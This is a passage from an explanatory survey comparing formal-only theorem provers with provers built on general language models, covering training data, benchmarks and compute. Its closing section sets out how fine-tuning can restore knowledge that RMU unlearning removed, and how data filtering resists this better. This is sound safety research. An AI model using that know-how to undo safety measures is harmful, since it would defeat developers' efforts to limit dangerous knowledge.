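Polu and Sutskever made this comparison with GPT-f in 2020. Their models are tiny by current standards, but the comparison is still useful because little else differed between versions. Some versions trained on web text before training on formal proofs. Others trained on web text and then on either computer code or WebMath, an equal mix of code, mathematics papers and text from a question-and-answer site. Each version then attempted about 1,000 validation theorems from set.mm.

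| Training before the formal proofs | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 31.58% |
| Web text | 32.34% | 39.61% |
| Web text, then code | 33.61% | 41.55% |
| Web text, then WebMath | 34.79% | 42.56% |

Training on web text and WebMath together added 5.8 percentage points to the smallest model's score, 9.7 to the 400-million-parameter model's, and 11.0 to the largest model's. The smallest model trained on this text also scored higher than the largest model trained without it.

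Other methods produced gains of a similar size. The smaller WebMath version gained 5.9 points from two rounds of training on its own searches, about as much as it had gained from the text. After the same two rounds, the larger version proved 47.3% of theorems with four attempts at each and 56.5% with 32. A prover trained without text could use both methods, though Polu and Sutskever tried them only on versions trained on text.

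General web text accounts for 8.0 of the larger model's 11.0 points. However, the 16 billion tokens of code or mathematics came only after 260 billion tokens of web text. No version was trained only on mathematics, so the experiment can't show whether mathematics alone would have done as well. That matters for the safety argument because a mathematics paper contains much less about people than an average web page.

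### Syntax, reasoning or scarce data

Training on web pages might help a model write Metamath just by teaching it to copy text and close brackets. Much of a Metamath step is copying. To apply the transitivity of equality to (3 + 2) = 5, the model has to write out the theorem, copy (3 + 2) from the goal and close every bracket it opens. It can learn to do this from almost any text with brackets and repeated phrases.

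Small improvements of this kind matter because the steps are long. Polu and Sutskever report each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next token, where 1 is a perfect score. The larger model had a perplexity of 1.040 from scratch and 1.024 after WebMath. For a step of 100 tokens, the typical probability of writing it correctly in one try is then

(1/1.040)^100 ≈ 0.02 from scratch, and

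(1/1.024)^100 ≈ 0.09 after WebMath.

A barely noticeable improvement on each token makes the whole step more than four times as likely.

Text might also teach something closer to reasoning, such as which intermediate expressions are worth trying. Polu and Sutskever accept that most of what carries over may be shallow, but they suspect some of it is more elaborate, because WebMath helped more than code alone. This evidence is weak because the difference is 1.2 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger, or roughly 12 and 10 theorems, which could be due to chance.

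The remaining possibility is that text makes up for a shortage of formal data. A model that already has useful features can use its few formal examples to learn what is specific to Metamath. This would explain why text helps larger models more, since they usually need more data. Going from 160 million to 700 million parameters added 2.6 points for models trained from scratch and 7.8 for models first trained on WebMath. Extra passes over the library would probably not have helped, because Polu and Sutskever kept the checkpoint of each model that best predicted unseen proofs. Even with text, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than the one with 700 million, which they think may be due to the small training set.

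All three explanations could be partly right, but they lead to different predictions about a prover with plenty of formal data. If text mostly makes up for a shortage of formal data, its advantage should fade as that data grows, but the advantage should last if text teaches things that formal proofs can't.

### A tie in geometry

Chervonyi and colleagues had far more formal data for AlphaGeometry2, because a program generated it. They fine-tuned a 3.3-billion-parameter version of Gemini, already trained on public mathematics datasets, on their geometry proofs and compared it with a model of the same size trained from scratch. The pretrained model began with a lower loss (smaller prediction errors), but after 200 billion tokens of geometry, the two had the same loss and did about equally well on the 50 olympiad problems.

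The tie on olympiad problems is limited evidence. Smaller models also did about as well, so the test may not be able to detect what text adds. Only 28 problems could show a difference, because the engine solves 16 alone and the system's language can't express another 6. The matching loss is better evidence because it doesn't depend on so few problems.

The two models proposed somewhat different points, and they solved more problems when their searches shared facts. Chervonyi and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on pictures of the diagrams as well as the written problems. It was no better than the others by itself, but it also improved the combined system. The improvement therefore seems to come from variety among the models, and pretraining on text is only one way to get it.

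It is tempting to conclude that text stops mattering once there is enough formal data. But the two studies differ in many other ways:

| | GPT-f | AlphaGeometry2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal data | about 1 billion tokens, almost all from a human library | about 300 million generated theorems |
| Formal training | 15 to 18 billion tokens, with many repeats | 200 billion tokens |
| Subject | many areas of mathematics | plane geometry |
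| What the model contributes | every step of the proof | extra points for the diagram |
| Earlier text | web pages, then code or WebMath | public mathematics datasets, on a version of Gemini |
| Parameters | 160 million to 700 million | 3.3 billion |
| Test | about 1,000 library theorems | 50 olympiad problems |

The breadth of the subject could matter as much as the amount of data. Proofs in plane geometry reuse the same few relations, such as equal angles and points on a circle. A library like set.mm contains many concepts that appear in only a handful of proofs but that mathematicians may have discussed at length in ordinary text. Geometry is both narrow and rich in data, so this comparison can't separate the effect of breadth from that of the amount of data.

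How much of the work the model does could also matter. A copying error ruins a Metamath step, whereas AlphaGeometry2's model only has to describe a few points before the engine takes over. That model also has little left to learn about notation, since Chervonyi and colleagues' models made hardly any syntax errors when they wrote entire proofs without the engine.

Provers also differ in how they split text into tokens. Early results suggested that GPT-f might do better with a specialised scheme than with the general one it took from GPT-3. The general scheme may have put the versions trained from scratch at a disadvantage, since the pretrained ones had already been trained with it. In geometry, Chervonyi and colleagues compared their own vocabularies of a few thousand tokens with a general one of 300,000 and found no difference in the number of problems solved.

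### More data from the same library

A cleaner test would change the amount of formal data and keep everything else the same. *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) comes close to this with an 837-million-parameter prover for Lean. Its basic training data pairs goals from Mathlib with the tactics people used on them. These examples are so scarce that after only a billion tokens of training the prover starts to overfit, memorising them at the expense of new theorems.

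They therefore made nine more kinds of exercise from the compiled proofs in the same library, which doesn't require anyone to write new mathematics. The proof of the election lemma in the section on formal libraries, for example, applies `Nat.lt_trans` to `hab` and `hbc`. A program can hide `hab` and ask the model to fill it in, ask what `hab` proves, or show only the goal and ask which lemma comes next.

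Training on all nine kinds of exercise raised the prover's success rate on 3,071 test theorems from 32.2% to 48.4%. Han and colleagues checked that this gain didn't come only from less overfitting. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the rate only to 33.6%.

All of these versions had trained on general English text and then on WebMath. Han and colleagues also trained versions without WebMath. The table shows each version's loss when predicting the tactic a person used (lower is better).

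| Formal training | With WebMath | Without WebMath | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tactics only | 1.02 | 1.59 | 0.57 |
| Tactics and the two exercises most like proving | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.18 |
| Tactics and the seven other exercises | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.09 |
| Tactics and all nine exercises | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.16 |

WebMath's advantage shrank by more than two thirds once the prover had more formal exercises. This is the best evidence here that text partly makes up for scarce formal data, since the library, the model and the subject stayed the same.

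WebMath still helped, though. For the version with seven extra exercises, where the difference in loss was smallest, removing WebMath cut the success rate from 46.0% to 40.4%. Han and colleagues conclude that their exercises complement text rather than replace it. Text may be especially useful in Lean, because Mathlib's theorem names contain so much abbreviated English. The versions without WebMath were still trained on general English, so the 5.6-point drop measures only what text about mathematics and code adds to other text. Removing all text would presumably have lowered the success rate further.

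### Exercises made from formal statements

If text mainly supplies practice with notation or makes up for scarce data, then suitable exercises might do the same job without any human prose. One source of exercises is the formal library itself. Rabe, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training*, used theorem statements and intermediate goals from HOL Light. A program reads each formula as a tree, hides one branch and asks the model to write it. From

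x = y → a + x = a + y

it might hide x = y and leave the model to find an assumption that makes the rest true. About 360,000 formulas produced nearly 26 million exercises.

Rabe and colleagues compared this with the usual method for ordinary text, which hides a run of symbols that may start or end halfway through an expression. They tested the models on theorems outside the training set and counted a success when any of eight guesses matched the original exactly.

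| Task | Hiding whole branches | Hiding runs of symbols (best version) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing type, such as "number" | 96.2% | 77.3% |
| Missing assumption | 40.9% | 3.3% |
| Missing side of an equation | 46.6% | 3.6% |

The models trained on runs of symbols rarely produced well-formed expressions, often because they stopped too early or too late. A model can therefore learn a lot of syntax from formal statements alone, but how much it learns depends heavily on the training task.

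Some of the wrong answers turned out to be good mathematics. When the model filled in missing assumptions, at least 26% of its answers gave new statements that an existing prover could prove. Some were worthless because they assumed something false. But when Rabe and colleagues added the provable statements to the library, the prover used 3,445 of 3,857 at least once. The favourite, with 1,728 uses, was

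b = a + c → a = b − c

for vectors. People had often proved it as a step inside longer proofs but had never added it to the library.

Rabe and colleagues trained their model from random weights, without any prose. They didn't compare it with a model trained on ordinary text, so their results don't show how much of the benefit of such text their training exercises recover.

### Exercises made from nothing

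Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *LIME*, went further and removed the mathematics as well. Their exercises use random strings and a single operation, substitution:

- Rule: A * A + B = C
- Substitution: A becomes a, B becomes b, C becomes d + e
- Result: a * a + b = d + e

The model sees two of these lines and has to write the third. The program picks new symbols for every exercise, so the model can't learn anything about a particular symbol. Wu and colleagues also discard the weights that represent individual symbols before training the model on formal mathematics.

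GPT-f does something similar when it matches a theorem to a goal. In the proof of 3 + 2 = 5, it has to work out that A is (3 + 2) and C is 5, which is the same task as the LIME exercise where the model finds a missing substitution. But that exercise can't teach a model to choose (4 + 1) for B.

Two hours of this training on one graphics processor improved results in four proof assistants. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the best LIME version. The model had eight guesses for the HOL Light figures and one for the others.

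| Task | From scratch | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing statement in an Isabelle proof | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| Complete an equation in HOL Light | 46.3% | 51.7% |
| Predict the next step in Metamath | 67.7% | 69.9% |
| Name a Lean lemma that never appears in training | 15.8% | 29.8% |

The HOL Light model trained first with LIME and then on Rabe and colleagues' hidden-branch exercises, so the two methods can be combined. Surprisingly, after training on meaningless symbols, the Lean model nearly doubled its success at producing descriptive names it had never seen. It presumably became better at reading the goal and assembling a name from familiar parts, rather than learning anything about the words.

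These scores count exact matches with what a person wrote, so a different but valid step is marked wrong. They don't show how many more theorems a prover would prove. They also don't show what share of text's benefit LIME provides, because the only text that Wu and colleagues tried lowered accuracy. Pretraining on English–German translation took 40 times as much computing as LIME and reduced accuracy on the Isabelle task from 20.4% to 17.2%. Translation is a narrow task, though, whereas GPT-f's gains came from predicting hundreds of billions of tokens of varied text. Pretraining on Metamath steps raised Isabelle accuracy to 23.1%, a smaller gain than LIME's random strings produced.

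### What share of text's benefit do they recover?

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, calculated a share directly. They compared three starting points for a 60-million-parameter model: random weights, LIME and ordinary pretraining on web text. The share that LIME recovers is

(score after LIME − score from scratch) / (score after text − score from scratch).

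For translating programs from Java to C#, this is (59.0 − 57.0) / (61.6 − 57.0) = 43.5%.

| Task | From scratch | LIME | Text | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 18.9 | 33.2 | 35.8 | 84.6% |
| Turning requests into formal commands | 38.6 | 73.7 | 81.0 | 82.8% |
| Turning questions into database queries | 28.2 | 75.2 | 83.1 | 85.6% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 17.2 | 50.4 | 77.5 | 55.1% |
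| Translating Java to C# | 57.0 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 43.5% |
| Predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction | 39.2 | 41.1 | 43.1 | 48.7% |

The average is 67%, but none of the tasks is theorem proving. The two with the least English, code and chemistry, have the lowest shares. If those shares applied to GPT-f, exercises like LIME would recover about 5 of the larger model's 11.0 points. This is a rough guess, since neither task requires anything like a proof.

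Even simpler exercises did nearly as well. In one that Wu and colleagues call Set, the model copies a sequence and leaves out repeats, so a a c b a b becomes a c b. This recovered 65% on average, compared with 46% for plain copying. LIME's usefulness therefore may not come from its logical operations.

Wu and colleagues then replaced pretraining with random weights. In each part of the model, the weights had the same average and spread as those of a model trained on exercises, and this recovered 39% of the benefit. Lowering the starting value of one group of parameters recovered 21%. So some of the benefit of pretraining can come from the size of the starting weights rather than from any skill or knowledge.

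Artificial exercises weren't more efficient than text either. A short run on Wikipedia recovered 77% in a third as many training steps as LIME. It beat LIME at translating code and tied with it on the chemistry task. Ordinary text seems to help even with tasks that involve hardly any ordinary language, though it's unclear from the experiment why.

Newer work covers a wider range of exercises, called procedural data because simple algorithms generate them. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of procedural data improve different skills. It also found that a model can take its attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence, from one pretrained model and its MLPs, which process each position separately, from another. This combination improves several skills at once.

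Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tested this kind of training on small algorithmic tasks and then on larger models. In one task, the model sees 30 pairs of symbols and has to recall the partner of one of them. Accuracy rose from 10% to 98% after practice with balanced brackets. For addition with the digits written backwards, the best exercise was predicting the next state of a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule. The gains disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols in each training sequence.

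Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came only from the size of the weights. They shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and accuracy fell sharply. The arrangement therefore matters, at least for the skills they measured. This needn't contradict Wu and colleagues, who in 2022 recovered 39% of text's benefit with a method that kept separate statistics for each part of the network. Wu and colleagues used another kind of network and mostly language tasks, and their method still left most of the benefit unexplained.

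Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters needed less of the usual training data when they were first trained on procedural data, which made up as little as 0.1% to 0.3% of the total. They reached the same loss with 67% of the usual code, or 86% of the usual data from a set of mathematics exercises, and also needed less ordinary English text. These reductions in training data don't measure what share of text's benefit the procedural data recovers.

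Jiang and colleagues' main experiments don't include a theorem prover. The direct test would be to train GPT-f's successor from random weights, after pretraining on procedural exercises, and after pretraining on text, then count the theorems each version proves. The exercises would add very little training compute. At 0.3% of GPT-f's 18 billion tokens of formal training, they would come to about 54 million tokens, and a program could write all of them.

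## How do these systems compare with provers built on general language models?

Outside olympiad geometry, the strongest provers of 2026 appear to build on general language models, and they are far ahead of any formal-only prover. It is unclear how much of that lead comes from human text, because these provers have also had far more computing power. AlphaProof is the prover most easily mistaken for a formal-only one, because it learns from its own proofs and takes its learning algorithm from AlphaZero.

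### AlphaProof

AlphaProof proves statements in Lean. DeepMind announced it in July 2024 and published its methods in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaZero had learned chess, shogi and Go from random weights and the rules of each game. AlphaProof starts with much more:

1. Its network first learns from computer code and mathematical text.
2. It then trains on Lean proofs written by people, so that it can propose sensible tactics from the beginning.
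3. A version of Gemini, fine-tuned for the job, translates about a million human problems into Lean. One problem can have many translations, and a press release from Nature Asia (2025) puts the total at 80 million statements.
4. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove these statements and trains on every proof that Lean accepts.

Allowing disproofs is useful because a bad translation often produces a false statement. AlphaProof can learn from refuting these statements, while a prover that could only search for proofs would waste computation on them.

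The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, as in Minimo, with a change for proofs that split. A tactic that starts a proof by induction leaves two goals, the base case and the induction step, and the prover needs both. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built an open prover on AlphaProof's plan, and they score a finished proof by its depth, the number of tactics on its longest branch, with a minus sign. A tactic that closes a goal outright therefore scores −1, and otherwise

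value(goal) = −1 + (lowest value among the new subgoals).

If the network estimates −1 for the base case and −3 for the induction step, the whole proof has an estimated value of −4. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof works on the subgoal with the worst value first, which here is the induction step. This order can save effort, because there is no point in finishing an easy base case if the induction step is hopeless.

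According to the same lectures, the network has 30 billion parameters. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which tested a slightly updated AlphaProof, gives 3 billion. The lower figure is probably right because it comes from people who ran the system.

For very hard problems, AlphaProof continues to train during the test. It makes variations of the problem, such as versions with one variable fixed or a weaker bound, and trains on the proofs it finds until it can solve the original.

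Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports the results of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 on that year's IMO problems. People translated the six problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

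Gemini also helped during the contest by suggesting answers. Lean needs a definite statement to prove, but four of the six problems required finding an answer, such as all pairs of numbers with a certain property. According to the *Nature* paper, as quoted in the chat thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, suggest hundreds of candidate answers, and the correct one was among them for every problem. AlphaProof solved three problems, all of this kind.

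AlphaProof is a general-model prover by the definition used here. It learned from human prose and human proofs, practised on human problems that Gemini had translated, and received its answers from Gemini. Only its reinforcement learning resembles AlphaZero. Kripner and Straka think the stages before reinforcement learning are necessary because producing valid and varied tactics is already difficult. Provers that start from random weights have the same trouble getting their first successes. DeepMind's results don't show how well AlphaProof would do without the first stage.

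### Lean provers in late 2026

The two usual tests for Lean provers are miniF2F, which has 244 competition problems in its test half, and *PutnamBench*, which has 672 problems in Lean from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. The *PutnamBench* problems cover algebra, analysis, number theory, geometry, combinatorics, probability and set theory.

There is little room left for improvement on miniF2F. Kripner and Straka report that Seed-Prover, made by ByteDance, proves 99.6% of the problems, and that Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover, proves 88.1% with 32 attempts per problem. Larger models don't always score higher on this test. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, at 88.9% and a version of Goedel-Prover-V2 with 8 billion at 90.2%, both with 8,192 attempts per problem.

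*PutnamBench* separated the systems better for a while. In January 2026, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 47 problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86, according to a copy of the leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). Hilbert, another open system, had solved 462, and Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 581. Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, led with 668.

By 30 September, the developers of five systems had claimed to solve all 672 problems, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). Four of the entries are marked "with answers", which presumably means that when a problem asked for an answer, the statement already contained it. One of these four, from NEAR AI, runs on DeepSeek V4, a general model. In *Aleph prover*, Logical Intelligence reports that the proofs behind its own perfect score took about six hours each on average and contained about 18 lemmas. The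 average cost was $73.98 per problem, or roughly $50,000 for the whole test, and the most expensive problem cost $1,468.74.

The table compares systems evaluated on the same version of a test, and a dash marks a missing figure. "Broad" means the usual mixture of web pages, code and mathematics that general models are trained on.

| System | Starting weights | Human text in training | Test | Score | Search budget | Date |
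|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, trained from scratch | random | library proofs without prose | about 1,000 set.mm theorems | 31.6% | 4 attempts | 2020 |
| GPT-f, trained on text first | language model | web pages, code, mathematics | about 1,000 set.mm theorems | 42.6% | 4 attempts | 2020 |
| AlphaGeometry | random | none | 30 IMO geometry problems | 25 (or 24) | 512 partial solutions | 2024 |
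| GPT-4 with AlphaGeometry's engine | general model | broad | 30 IMO geometry problems | 15 | – | 2024 |
| NanoProof | random | general mathematical text, Lean proofs, translated problems | miniF2F, DeepMind's version | 50.8% | 16 attempts | October 2026 |
| Minimo | random | axioms and a few English labels | *PutnamBench* | – | – | 2024 |
| AlphaProof | language model | code, mathematics, Lean proofs, translated problems | *PutnamBench* | – | – | 2025 |
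| GPT-5 | general model | broad | *PutnamBench* | 28 of 672 | 1 attempt, 10 tool calls | January 2026 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | general model | broad | *PutnamBench* | 47 of 672 | 1,024 attempts | January 2026 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | general model | broad | *PutnamBench* | 86 of 672 | 184 attempts | January 2026 |
| Hilbert | general models | broad | *PutnamBench* | 462 of 672 | 1,840 attempts on average | January 2026 |
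| Seed-Prover 1.5 | general model | broad | *PutnamBench* | 581 of 672 | 10 processor-days per problem | January 2026 |
| Aleph Prover | – | – | *PutnamBench* | 668 of 672 | $68 per problem on average | January 2026 |
| Aleph Prover | – | – | *PutnamBench* | 672 of 672 | $74 per problem on average | August 2026 |
| NEAR AI's prover | general model | broad | *PutnamBench* | 672 of 672 | – | September 2026 |

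Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, a page that collects scores, lists AlphaProof at 56.1%. It lists Seed-Prover 1.5 at 580 problems and 87.9%, which implies a test of 660 problems. The page gives no problem count for AlphaProof, so the 56.1% could refer to a different set of problems. *Compile to Compress* (2026) also uses a 660-problem version, on which its best model, with about 32 billion parameters, solved 110.

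The software that checks the proofs can also affect a score. Kripner and Straka came across invalid proofs that Lean REPL, a program for running Lean interactively, had accepted. They now export every proof NanoProof finds as ordinary Lean code and check it separately.

### General models working as agents

A language model working as an agent can run programs, read the results and try again. In theorem proving, it usually writes some Lean, reads the error messages and edits the proof. One "attempt" can include any number of runs of the Lean compiler, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of how much the model searched, as a reply in a chat thread started by Xue (2026) points out.

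The GPT-5 row in the table shows a weak version of such an agent. General models given more freedom did far better at about the same time. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* reports that the best set-up in a test of ordinary coding agents on *PutnamBench* found 213 proofs, more than twice as many as Goedel-Prover-V2 in January's table. G-Research says this would have placed third on the December 2025 leaderboard. The agents had no special training in proving theorems beyond whatever Lean their makers had already included in training.

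Results from the 2025 Putnam are more informative because the problems were new. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the contest and the other 4 over the following days. Its proof of the first problem was 652 lines long and took 110 minutes and seven million tokens. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11. Six weeks after the contest, Liu (2026) announced in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* that an open agent built entirely on Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 had solved all 12. Solutions may well have been online by then, but unmodified general models had at least caught up with systems that companies had trained for the purpose.

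Specialised systems still led on research mathematics in May 2026. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* reports results from that month on 41 theorems from recent papers. Aleph proved 14, and GPT-5.5 proved 7, the same number as Aristotle, a specialised system from the company Harmonic. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 proved 6 each. These figures come from Aleph's maker, and Aleph may itself call on general models, so they don't show that specialised training made the difference.

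The systems rank in a similar order on lean-eval, a public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* lists Aleph at 31 of 60 problems, Aristotle at 27 and Claude Opus 4.7, with human guidance, at 19. However, the problems were not a neutral sample. The organiser explains on the Lean website that he hoped most would be too hard for public general models, and that he usually dropped a problem if a single query to Aristotle could solve it. By early September, AxiomProver led the same leaderboard with 264 problems solved, so both the test and the provers had changed considerably.

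Aristotle shows that the line between the two kinds of system has blurred. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes it as a fine-tuned model with Monte Carlo tree search and a separate pipeline for informal reasoning. It reached gold-medal level at IMO 2025, as did an experimental OpenAI model that used no formal language. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that the OpenAI model read the problems as the contestants did, wrote its proofs in prose without any tools, and solved five of the six, by OpenAI's account.

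### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

By the autumn of 2026, general models were working on problems well beyond those in contests. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased internal model. They form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI says they include solutions to hundreds of open problems.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most of the results followed one fixed procedure and took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds, citing Scientific American, that nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt. AlphaProof needed a far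 more elaborate search to solve three school problems.

Nobody has independently verified OpenAI's full collection of results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that a sign error turned up within a day, after which OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, which makes a mistake in the reasoning much less likely. However, the Lean statement may not match the manuscript's claim, and Lean doesn't check whether a result is new.

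It isn't clear from these reports how the model produced the Lean proofs, but OpenAI has described the process for an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which in August presented ten results on open problems. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model found the arguments, people then used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model wrote the proofs in Lean only after that. AlphaProof, by contrast, searches for its proofs in Lean from the start.

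### Where formal-only provers have led

Olympiad geometry is the only field in which formal-only provers have clearly beaten general models, and their lead was temporary. AlphaGeometry was well ahead of GPT-4 in 2024, but a year later the OpenAI model mentioned above solved the IMO 2025 geometry problem in prose. Specialized geometry systems are probably still much faster and cheaper to run.

In first-order logic and HOL Light, formal-only provers did well against the conventional prover E and a model that imitated human proofs. Neither comparison included a general language model, so we can't tell from them how a current one would do on the same problems.

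In the GPT-f comparison, the formal-only version scored about eleven points lower on general library mathematics. No formal-only prover seems to have a score on the current tests of contest problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. One would presumably do badly, since Minimo proved only elementary facts. Formal-only provers are even further from handling research mathematics.

NanoProof comes closest to filling the gap. It starts from random weights and has a released dataset of 92,927 human-written Lean proofs, but its training begins with general text about mathematics, so it isn't formal-only either. Some of its methods would suit a formal-only prover well. For example, it randomly renames hypotheses during training to train the model to ignore their names, and it discards any step that leads back to an earlier goal, which removed 18% of the otherwise valid steps in one run.

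### Why general-model provers are ahead

**Compute.** A common estimate for the number of operations needed to train a language model is six times its parameters times its training tokens. For the largest GPT-f trained from scratch, this gives

6 × 700 million × 18 billion ≈ 7.6 × 10¹⁹.

Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining Qwen2.5, the general model behind the open prover BFS-Prover, took around 10²⁴ operations, about 13,000 times as many as NanoProof. They also estimate that NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. Differences this large probably affect how well the systems perform.

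Scores also depend on the budget for each problem. On January's leaderboard, Aleph solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with a limit of $400 and 668 with a limit of $1,400. The difference between the lowest and highest limits is 168 problems, more than Goedel-Prover-V2 solved in total.

But the effects of compute and text are hard to separate, because a developer needs enough training data to make use of more compute. Web text supplies trillions of tokens at little cost, while training quickly exhausts a formal library. Outside plane geometry, program-generated theorems have tended to become too easy or too dull, so giving Minimo 13,000 times the compute might only produce longer equations about the identity element.

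The ability to read informal problems makes a large difference to what a prover is good for. A formal-only prover needs a person or another model to state the problem, and at IMO 2024 AlphaProof also needed Gemini to guess the answers. Reading also affects training, since the 80 million statements that AlphaProof practised on exist only because a model could read a million problems in prose. It can't explain the *PutnamBench* scores, however, because every prover receives those problems in Lean.

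The best evidence that planning in prose helps a prover comes from BFS-Prover-V2. Its 32-billion-parameter version proved 86.1% of miniF2F, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner raised this to 95.1%, which removed nearly two thirds of the failures. Some of this gain may come from the extra computing rather than the prose. A plan can also be a list of lemmas in Lean, which a formal-only prover could in principle learn to write. Nobody seems to have trained one to do this at contest level, whereas general models can already do it because they have read so many human explanations of proofs.

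General language models have probably read solutions to many *PutnamBench* problems, which go back to 1962. Kripner and Straka point out that outsiders can't check this for provers built on Qwen2.5, because its training data is not public. Several systems also did well on the 2025 Putnam contest, which suggests that memory isn't the main reason for high scores. Private tests can also help separate memory from ability. One is ProofBench, which Epoch AI describes as using 100 unpublished problems at graduate or advanced undergraduate level.

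For research, knowing the literature is an advantage rather than a flaw in the test. Scientific American reports that, according to experts who read the proofs, two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The poor citation is bad scholarship, but a lot of mathematics gets done when somebody notices that a method from one paper solves a problem in another. A formal-only prover can draw only on what is in its library, and recent ideas usually take years to get there.

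Compute and planning probably explain most of the gap on contest problems, while knowledge of the literature should matter more in research. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether search with small models can compete with large general models at equal compute. They have released their data, code and weights, so someone could retrain NanoProof without the general mathematical text. That would provide the missing miniF2F score for a formal-only prover, although the prover would still train on problems that a general model had translated.

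## Does filtering before training resist fine-tuning better than removal afterwards?

A developer who wants a prover that knows nothing about people can filter the training data, which at its most extreme produces a formal-only prover. The alternative is unlearning, which means taking a general model that already proves theorems well and training it to lose the unwanted knowledge. General models are so much stronger that unlearning would be the obvious choice if its effects lasted. But fine-tuning might restore the knowledge, and anyone with the model's weights can fine-tune it, including the developer, who will often want to. Experiments comparing the two methods have covered only single topics, such as medicine, in models otherwise trained on ordinary text.

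### Counting tokens until a model catches up

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to give a model the knowledge that somebody kept from it or removed. The usual test goes like this:

1. Train a baseline model on all the data.
2. Train another model of the same size on the data without the topic. To test removal instead, apply a removal method to a copy of the baseline.
3. Fine-tune the filtered or treated model on text about the missing topic, and test it at regular intervals.
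4. Stop when it does as well as the baseline, and count the tokens it needed.

If L(n) is the model's loss on fresh text about the topic after n tokens of fine-tuning, and L₀ is the baseline's loss on the same text, then

tamper resistance = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ L₀.

Some researchers count correct answers to questions instead of measuring loss, and this turns out to matter a lot.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The topic to be removed was biology. A weak filter dropped the articles that a classifier labelled as biology, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. To remove biology after training, the paper used RMU, a widely used method.

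| Treatment | Biology tokens until the model caught up |
|---|---|
| Removal afterwards with RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the unfiltered training text, or about 137 million tokens. The strictly filtered model needed fine-tuning on about two thirds of that amount, so it was learning the subject almost from scratch. The RMU model needed about a tenth, which is hard to explain unless most of the biology was still in its weights.

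### Why removed knowledge comes back

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It acts on the network's internal activity. Let h(x) be the activity that a text x produces at a certain layer, and h₀(x) the activity it produced there before treatment. RMU trains the model to make

- ‖h(x) − r‖² small for text about the unwanted topic, where r is a fixed random vector, and
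- ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² small for all other text.

The model then produces nonsense about the unwanted topic and behaves as before on other topics. But this objective doesn't require the model to lose the weights that store the facts. A small change to the network can meet it by diverting the activity, and a small change is easy to reverse.

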